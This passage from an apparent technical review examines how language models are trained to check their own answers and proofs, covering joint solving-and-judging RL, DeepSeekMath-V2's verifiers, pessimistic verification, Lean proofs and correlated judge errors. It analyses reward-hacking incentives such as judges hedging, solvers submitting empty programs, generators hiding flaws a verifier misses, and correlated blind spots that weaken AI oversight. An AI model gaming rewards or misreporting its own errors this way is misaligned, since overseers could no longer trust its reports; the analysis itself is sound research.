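Singh and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems, with test cases as the rule-based checker. At each step, the model writes four programs for a problem and then makes four comparisons between them. Each comparison produces two ratings, rescaled to values $v_A$ and $v_B$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

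$$r = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a rating gets no reward unless it is within 0.2 of the true value. If A is right and B is wrong, ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 get a total reward of 0.9, while ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 get 0.45. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of these differences still affects training.

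In the comparison with solving-only training, each model produced eight responses per problem. The solving-only model wrote eight programs, while the joint model wrote four programs and four judgments. The table shows the joint model's advantage over three alternatives, in percentage points.

| Alternative | How each model chose its answer | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
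| Solving only | One attempt, no selection | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| Solving only | Tournament for both | +3.6 | +1.9 | +8.9 |
| Joint training with single grades | Tournament against single grading | +6.5 | +6.8 | +7.3 |
| Joint training on stale solutions | Tournament for both | +5.2 | +4.2 | +6.1 |

The joint model solved more problems even though it practised on half as many programs. Most of the gain seems to come from writing better programs. If the model had become much better at choosing between programs, its lead should have grown once both models had 16 attempts to choose from, but the lead is almost the same in both rows. Singh and colleagues nevertheless read the second row as evidence that training improved the model's ability to compare. Some improvement in judging could still be hidden, because selection has less to add when a model's individual attempts are better.

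The third row mixes the effect of training with the effect of the selection method. Before any of this training, switching from single grading to the tournament raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 6.7 on CodeContests, so much of the lead over single-grade training could come from that switch. The training itself did make some difference on CodeContests, where the solver from pairwise training scored about 6 points higher without selection.

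For the last row, the model practised comparing programs that its untrained version had written before the run began. It scored 1.6 and 2.3 points below the solving-only model (second row) on the two versions of LiveCodeBench, but 2.8 points above it on CodeContests. In the RISE experiments, practising on solutions from another run made the model worse at judging but hardly affected its solving. Both results suggest that practising on the model's current mistakes works better, but V1's training results come from a single small model.

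### Two ways to collapse under true labels

Every label in this training came from running the programs, so the model could not earn a reward for solving a problem by approving its own wrong answer, as a self-grading model can. Training still collapsed in two ways until Singh and colleagues added safeguards.

In the first collapse, the judge rated everything near the middle of the scale. Without the 0.2 threshold, a rating of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 whether the program is right or wrong. The table shows the average reward for ratings of 0.5 and 1 when the program has a 50 or 70 percent chance of being right.

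| Rating | No threshold, 50% chance | No threshold, 70% chance | Threshold, 50% chance | Threshold, 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A judge that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones earns an average reward of 0.5 by guessing. It earns the same by hedging, rating every answer 0.5, without ever being badly wrong. Singh and colleagues attribute the collapse to this safety. But reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, and a judge with any skill earns more by committing to a verdict, so safety can't be the whole explanation. Hedging may also be hard to unlearn, because once every rating is 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the judging half of the objective provides no training signal.

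The threshold gives no reward for hedging, so even a blind guess does better. Without the threshold, the model's ability to solve problems also collapsed. But the threshold pushes ratings to the ends of the scale even when the judge is uncertain. The tournament uses the gap between ratings as a measure of confidence, and that gap is less meaningful if most ratings are close to 1 or 10.

In the second collapse, the solver wrote empty or trivially wrong programs, which are very easy to judge. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.7 for judging its attempts. A genuine attempt then earns 0.9 on average (0.2 for solving plus 0.7 for judging). An empty program earns nothing for solving, but rating two empty programs as wrong earns the full judging reward of 1, so the total is higher. On a problem that the model solves 80 percent of the time,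 with the same judging reward of 0.7, a genuine attempt earns 1.5, which is more than the 1 for an empty program.

Singh and colleagues removed this reward by training only on pairs with at least one correct program. Four empty programs then form no training pairs and receive no reward.

The calculations show why giving up increases the reward, but the update applies only the solving reward to a program's tokens, so the model can't learn to give up directly from the verification reward. It probably drifts toward giving up through the parameters that solving and verifying share. Once all the attempts at a problem fail, the solving half of the objective no longer counteracts this drift.

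Neither safeguard stops the judge from approving everything. Rating both programs 1 earns 0.5 on a pair with one correct program and 1 on a pair with two. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, this strategy averages 0.75. It also makes every pair a tie, which is the saturation that comparison was supposed to fix.

### When every candidate is wrong

A tournament always has a winner, so if all four answers to Tim's problem are wrong, it returns a wrong answer. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of problems with at least one right attempt. In an experiment by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1 percent of the time. Their method of choosing among the attempts reached 86.5 percent. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1 percent, because all five attempts failed on the other 7.9 percent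 of tasks.

V1's ratings could show when two programs are both bad, since both should get low ratings. But the tournament keeps only the difference between the ratings, so 2 and 1 count the same as 10 and 9. Guan and Du let their judges answer "no preference" when two solutions are equally wrong. If every judge does so, a coin flip decides which solution advances, and the sign that both may be wrong is discarded.

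V1's training may make the problem worse. It never trains the judge on pairs of wrong programs, so the judge can learn that if one program is wrong, the other must be right. If every program in a set were wrong, the judge would then rate a wrong one highly. Testing the trained model on pairs of wrong programs would show whether this happens.

A system can be good at choosing the best of several answers but bad at recognizing when all of them are wrong. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables by choosing among several candidate analyses, with an option to reject them all. It chose a correct candidate 86.3 percent of the time when there was at least one, but when all were wrong, it rejected them only 10.2 percent of the time.

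Ranking wrong answers can still help during training. When every attempt at a problem fails, a judge can give GRPO a training signal by rewarding the attempts with better reasoning. Kwok and colleagues added such a reward to the usual one for correct answers when training Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and the model reached the same accuracy in about 10 percent fewer steps. They applied the extra reward to all groups, so the reduction may not come only from groups in which every answer was wrong.

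## How can self-checking be trained on proofs, where there is no answer key?

The grounded methods described so far rely on a program that compares a final answer with the key or runs test cases. Neither check works for a written proof. Suppose the task is to prove that $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 6 for every whole number $n$. The problem states the conclusion, so every attempt ends with it, and a program that checked only the ending would pass them all.

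A model can reach a correct numerical answer through bad reasoning. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could get correct answers on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. But its proofs had so many errors and gaps that they earned only 13 of 42 points. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and often approve them when checking.

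Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had experts grade a limited number of proofs and trained a verifier to reproduce the grades. The verifier then supplied the reward for a second model, the generator, which learned to write proofs and assess them honestly.

### Catching invented flaws

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

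In the example, a good proof factors $n^3 - n$ into $(n-1)n(n+1)$ and uses the fact that among three consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. A proof that omits the reason one of them is a multiple of 3 might get 0.5. A proof that only checks the first ten values of $n$ gets 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues and predicts the score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so a prediction of 0.5 for a worthless proof still earns half the reward. The verifier could also earn the full reward while listing an issue that doesn't exist. It might correctly give the ten-case proof a 0, but justify the score by claiming that $2^3 - 2$ is 8, when the proof correctly gives 6. A generator that revised its proof to satisfy this critique would replace a correct value with a wrong one.

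To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those scores. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the verdict. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

A correct score with an invented flaw now receives little or no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had already rewarded the verifier for getting high scores from it. New expert scores would have been a stronger test.

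### Paying a model to admit its mistakes

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the generator gives itself $s'$, and the generator's critique gets a meta-verification score of $m$, a properly formatted response earns

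$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table shows the reward when the critique is sound, so that $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and 0 if the generator rates it as perfect. A half-right proof earns 0.62 if rated accurately and 0.50 if rated as perfect. The 0.50 is probably too high, because a critique that misses the gap in the proof should get a lower $m$, and at $m = 0$ the reward falls to 0.38. A perfect proof rated as perfect earns 1.

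The model gains nothing by failing on purpose, since a sincere attempt with the same admission earns at least 0.24. The small weight on candour can also have a large effect on training. If all eight attempts at a problem are worthless and the model admits it in two of them, the rewards differ by only 0.24. But if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as the original version does, those two attempts get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the difference were 1.

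The reward for fooling the verifier is larger still. Suppose a proof is wrong, but the verifier has a probability $q$ of scoring it 1 instead of 0. With a critique that always gets full marks, calling the proof perfect has an expected reward of $q$. Admitting that it is worthless has an expected reward of

$$0.76q + 0.24(1-q) = 0.24 + 0.52q$$

The false claim earns a higher expected reward when $q$ is above one-half. This threshold is stricter than the one in FABSVer, where a model gains by approving any answer with more than a one-third chance of being right. But both expected rewards rise with $q$, so the generator gains from making a flaw harder to spot, whatever it then says about the proof.

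The formula also compares the self-assessment with the verifier's assessment, which may be wrong. If the generator reports a fatal error that the verifier misses, its reward falls from 1 to 0.76. The training therefore encourages the generator to admit only the errors that the verifier can find. The generator's prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but this is true only when the verifier detects the cheating.

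### When people stop supplying the labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the experts took longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the grading step by step, and in the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent critiques. If a critique reports a problem, the meta-verifier judges it several times, and the critique is confirmed if most of those judgments agree with it. If enough confirmed critiques give the proof the lowest score it received, that score becomes its label. If no problem is confirmed, the label is 1. All other proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

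Running more critiques helps when the verifier can find a flaw but usually doesn't. If each critique has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, 32 critiques have a 97 percent chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier can't detect the flaw, no number of critiques will help. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to approve proofs like it. The meta-verifier can dismiss false alarms, but it can't prevent this error because it reviews only critiques that report a problem.

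The system's remaining connection to human judgment is mostly indirect. Expert scores shaped the first verifier and the meta-verifier, but they are a less reliable guide to new proofs as those become harder and less like the ones the experts graded. Shao and colleagues also checked the automatic labels and report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

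The generator and verifier are also closely related. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from its parameters. From the second round on, they started the verifier from a model that combined both skills, made by fine-tuning on selected outputs from the previous round. The generator's updates don't change the verifier, so the verifier is external during that phase. However, the two probably share many blind spots, which carry over from one round to the next. The method is an indirect form of grounded self-verification when it uses human labels, but comes much closer to self-grading without them.

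*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies on expert annotations of each proof to train a verifier. It also uses a meta-verifier to supply the reward, but the meta-verifier's prompt includes these annotations and instructs it to compare the verifier's critique strictly with them rather than grade the proof afresh. The reward can therefore penalize missed errors as well as invented ones, but only on proofs that an expert has already annotated.

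### Who judged the results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 used its final generator both to write proofs and to check them. It started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. For each of the 64 best proofs, it then picked eight critiques, favoring those that had found problems, and wrote one revision per critique. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts saw only the highest-scoring proofs.

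| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of DeepMind's olympiad system on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |
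| 91 in-house problems, one attempt at a time | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | Repeated revision raised the average score | DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier |

The contest results are strong evidence that the model can prove hard theorems. The comparison on in-house problems is weaker evidence, because the generator was trained to score well with this kind of verifier and the other models were not. On the shortlisted problems, the proofs the generator rated highest also scored better with the verifier. This shows that the generator's ratings agree with the verifier's, but not that they are accurate, as Shao and colleagues conclude. The contests provide better evidence of accuracy, because the generator usually identified the genuine gaps in its proofs of problems it hadn't fully solved.

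*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeekMath-V2 independently on IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro, grading itself, scored 58.7. Five out of six is also no longer the best result on the olympiad. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks in July 2026. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also completed that year's contest. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited it, three past medallists reviewed the audits, and the system that wrote the proofs received no grades.

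### Later systems drop the self-assessment reward

Qu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, partly by having it imitate 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2. For reinforcement learning, they used a marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 3 Pro, in place of an answer key. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the scheme to grade each proof out of 7 points.

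After imitation training, the model scored 39.5 percent on IMO-ProofBench and 33.3 percent on ProofBench. Reinforcement learning left the first score almost unchanged, at 40.0, but raised the second to 44.9. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward hacking, where a model raises its marks without improving its proofs. The evaluator agreed with the automatic grader on most problems but found it sometimes slightly generous. That grader was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the final tests, while GPT-OSS-20B supplied the rewards in training.

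The Nemotron system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* follows DeepSeekMath-V2 more closely, but the researchers set the reward's weight on self-assessment to 0 when training its proof writer by reinforcement learning. The system still reached the gold-medal threshold at IMO 2026 with 30 points, so rewarding self-assessment isn't essential for writing good proofs. The result doesn't show whether removing that reward made the model less honest about its errors, because the system used separate verification calls to decide which proofs to keep.

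Official graders marked the Nemotron proofs, so the result is a good test of automatic grading. They gave full credit on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier had estimated a total of about 32, as did a jury of three outside models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The verifier and the jury gave too much credit on the same two problems, which the researchers call a shared blind spot.

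### Rejecting a proof on one objection

DeepSeekMath-V2's search ends before its 16-round limit only if a proof passes all 64 checks. Huang and colleagues call rejecting a proof over a single reported flaw "pessimistic verification." They argue that majority voting barely helps because checks rarely notice subtle errors. Suppose each check finds a particular flaw 30 percent of the time. A majority of seven independent checks would find it only 13 percent of the time, but at least one would find it 92 percent of the time. But if each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 5 percent of the time, requiring all seven to pass would reject 30 percent of correct proofs.

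The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. A second version splits the proof into short passages and focuses each check on one passage. The version that worked best, progressive verification, checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

With GPT-5-mini on 300 human-graded olympiad solutions, up to seven progressive checks cut the false acceptance rate from about 32 to 16 percent but raised the share of correct proofs rejected from 8 to 14 percent. If each check had missed errors independently, three would have cut false acceptances to about 3 percent, so the model must miss many of the same errors repeatedly. However, the test also counts any solution short of full marks as wrong, including some with very small faults.

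Huang and colleagues then read some of the rejections of proofs that the human graders had marked correct.

| Verifier | Critical error that graders missed | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Strong models were often right to object, so their true error rates are lower than the benchmark suggests. The small Qwen model mostly invented flaws, and more checks would give it more chances to invent them. Pessimism therefore works best with a verifier that rarely raises false alarms, or with a meta-verifier to screen them out.

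Better checking also improved Gemini 3 Pro's olympiad proofs. The model revised each proof until it passed verification, and the researchers graded the final proofs by hand. Its score on IMO 2025 rose from 13 points to 17 with twelve simple checks, and to 22 with progressive verification, which used a quarter fewer tokens than the simple checks. Each figure comes from one set of six proofs, and the score on Problem 5 fell from 6 to 4 with both methods.

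The Nemotron system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments approve it. This rule rejected 81 percent of the correct proofs in a deliberately difficult sample. The researchers accept this because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas a false acceptance ends the search. Even so, a jury of outside models gave two of the 25 accepted proofs less than full marks. One had a minor gap, and the other depended on a symmetry argument that a counterexample refutes. All three versions of Nemotron had given both proofs eight perfect scores out of eight, so no stricter vote among them would have rejected either proof.

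Research problems make these difficulties worse, since nobody has a reference proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that rejects a proof if any reviewer finds a concrete fatal defect, even if other reviewers approve it. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports a failure in a system that required unanimous approval and counted a technical error in a check as a rejection, so one failed call could block a proof. The system also saved its verifier's critiques for later attempts, so mistaken criticism could mislead them.

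### Formal proof as an alternative

A proof can be checked mechanically if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it with separate checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

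The kernel could supply the reward in RLVR, and it would reject fluent but invalid arguments. Its main drawback is the work of translating proofs into formal language. Huang and colleagues cite a system that needs, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to prove one Putnam problem formally.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. That version can't be proved, but if a mistranslation made a theorem too easy, the kernel would accept a proof of it. In a collection of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed it did. If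 a model in training chose its own formal statements, it could earn rewards by proving easier ones.

A bug in the kernel could also let a false proof through. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean now includes several independent kernels, one of which has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Breitner, who supervised that work, hasn't seen an agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

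Some systems combine formal and informal checking. *Magenta* (2026) describes one that reasons informally, has Lean check a formal version, and then uses a model to judge whether the formal proof covers the whole informal argument. Lean guarantees that the formal steps are valid, but the system still relies on a model to judge whether they prove the required statement.

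## Why does a model overlook its own mistakes?

A model that misses the word "each" in Tim's cable problem gets 42. If it misses the word again while checking, every later step looks right and it approves the answer. A solver and its judge have correlated errors if the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the same model produced it:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong, own answer}) > P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong, another model's answer})$$

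A judge that approves everything doesn't meet this definition, since it accepts every wrong answer, whatever its source. The comparison can also mislead when some models' mistakes are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that verifiers have more trouble detecting the errors of stronger models. In the *Hard2Verify* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But all three judges found errors more easily in the weakest model's solutions, so Gemini's own errors may have been harder to spot.

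*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allowed for both problems. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation that didn't reveal which model wrote them. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 percent of comparable ones of its own.

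On questions about medical images, which are a hard test, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers on average. False acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions.

### What three checks are worth

Suppose a judge passes 55 percent of wrong answers. If three checks err independently, only 17 percent of wrong answers pass all three. But suppose that half of the wrong answers are blind spots, which always pass, and the rest pass 10 percent of the time. One check still passes 55 percent, but the share that passes three is

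$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.5005$$

The table shows the effect when the solver is right 70 percent of the time and the judge accepts every right answer.

| | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 70.0% |
| One check | 55% | 80.9% |
| Three independent checks | 17% | 93.3% |
| Three checks with blind spots | 50% | 82.3% |

The two cases look the same after one round of checking. With more checks, the independent judge approaches 100 percent, while the judge with blind spots never exceeds 82.4 percent.

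Extra checks can make the result worse. If each check also rejects 5 percent of right answers at random, the judge with blind spots gets 80.1 percent after one check and 80.0 percent after three. The two extra checks reject more right answers and catch too few wrong ones to make up for it.

Jin and colleagues found that blind spots persisted when they fed each verdict back to the model and let it revise its answer. After five rounds, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted. The model had corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

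### Where the shared mistakes come from

A model that doesn't know a fact when it answers still doesn't know it when it checks. It may also misread the question the same way twice. Jin and colleagues hid the models' wrong answers from them and had them solve the problems again. In 79 percent of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. The hidden answers can't have influenced the new ones, so much of the repetition must come from what the model knows and how it interprets the question and the image.

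Separate attempts can also make the same mistake. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes AI agents that build computer models of factories. Of 30 errors that raised no warning, 15 were the same error. The agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but didn't stop the operator, so the program counted the break as working time.

A written solution can also make a judge overlook mistakes by leading it through the same steps. *MedPhysBench* (2026) compares how models check a colleague's medical physics calculation when they see the whole worksheet or only the result. Seeing the worksheet made the small open model gpt-oss-20b more likely to approve both right and wrong answers. It wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of correct worksheets, compared with 38.7 percent of correct results shown alone, but it also caught fewer of the planted errors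 when it saw the worksheet.

Stronger models showed no such trade-off. Five of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, caught at least 96.7 percent of the planted errors in both formats and wrongly flagged at most 4 percent of correct calculations. However, most of the planted errors were large, and none had been made by the model checking them.

### The same error in someone else's message

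Some models can correct an error but don't do so when it appears in their own response. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished response, then checked whether the model reached the right answer. He defined the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own response})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

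If a model recovers from 60 percent of the errors in the user's messages but only 21 percent of those in its own responses, its blind spot is 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a response that corrects itself. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

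Planted errors exaggerate how much this explains. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. A lack of knowledge is at least as likely to explain most of the errors they missed. The medical image results fit this, since those judges favoured their own errors even though nothing in the conversation showed who had made them.

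In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated a wrong intermediate result in a message from the user, a tool or a memory store. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, this significantly raised the model's likelihood of pointing out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the result inside the model's own reasoning had little effect. But the final answers barely changed, because the messages mainly made the models report errors that they could often already work around without mentioning them.

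Whether a solution is labeled as the model's own could matter for joint training. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method presents the solution as the model's own earlier turn, while RISE presents it as a response without naming an author. Comparing the two formats within one method would show whether the label affects what the judge learns.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Two models from different companies may still have learned from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and considered only questions that both models got wrong, since accurate models will agree on right answers anyway.

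| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so models can be expected to agree more often than random choice would predict. But some pairs agreed more than others. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The researchers also found correlated errors in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

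Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60, including 55 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, or 9 questions, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers right, four more than the true 60. The judges in the experiment inflated the scores of weaker models in this way, especially models from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

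Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern among judges that read written answers. Their measure of similarity compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

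On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate agree 82 percent of the time. If two models with the same accuracy agree 91 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version of $\kappa$ also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent to 41). A preference for familiar writing could explain part of this. But Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models' multiple-choice answers, where writing style plays no role, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

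In experiments from September and October 2026, even judges that work in very different ways made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two kinds of judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*: ordinary language models, which reason before giving a verdict, and two "decision models", which return only probabilities. They took each decision model's most confident wrong verdicts and counted how often three language models gave the same verdict.

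| Decision model | Language models repeat the error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Some of these errors are debatable. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with each other in 62 of those cases. The judges may also share training material, since the Decider is based on a Qwen model and its training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. The results therefore don't explain why the judges agree, but they show that judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes.

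### Which remedies add new information

Running the same check again usually adds little. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had GPT-6.1 click on targets in screenshots. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17 percent of its wrong clicks, while a cheaper model from another family caught 61 percent, though it also flagged more clicks overall.

Starting a fresh conversation isn't enough either. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI models wrote programs for the video game Seaquest and monitors to detect when the programs failed. Monitors written in the same session as the program missed 27 percent of 168 failures, and those written in a fresh session missed 33 percent. Asking the model specifically for a monitor helped more. The checks that models built into their programs unprompted raised an alarm in 48 percent of failing cases and 23 percent of working ones. Monitors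 that the same models wrote on request raised an alarm in 75 percent of failing cases and 8 percent of working ones.

The same model can therefore supply new information if it has to observe something it hasn't observed before. For Tim's problem, asking how much Hulu alone costs would direct attention to the word "each" better than asking whether 42 is right. Jin and colleagues tried this with medical images. The model first named a visual detail that would separate its answer from a rival answer. A fresh call to the model then described that detail without seeing either answer, and the verdict was based on that description. An early version overturned 24 percent of wrong acceptances but also 12 percent of right ones. The final method reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

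A different model can bring different knowledge, but a large panel is worth fewer votes than it has members. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent if the errors had been independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than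 one expected if their errors were independent. However, the correct labels came from the majority of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

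How a system uses the extra answers also matters. In the screenshot experiment, GPT-6.1 missed 13.67 percent of 600 targets. Combining three of its attempts reduced this to 12.67 percent, and a simple vote among three different models reduced it to 12.33 percent. When Shi and colleagues instead used a scoring model and a direct comparison to choose among the three models' clicks, the miss rate fell to 9.33 percent, so the vote had discarded correct answers from the other models.

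A larger model helps if it knows something that the solver doesn't. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that reviewers from different models found between 35 and 58 percent of factual errors, depending partly on how capable they were. But size doesn't make a model's errors independent of the solver's. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched to more expensive models from the same companies, the new models still repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors and 79.8 percent of the Decider's.

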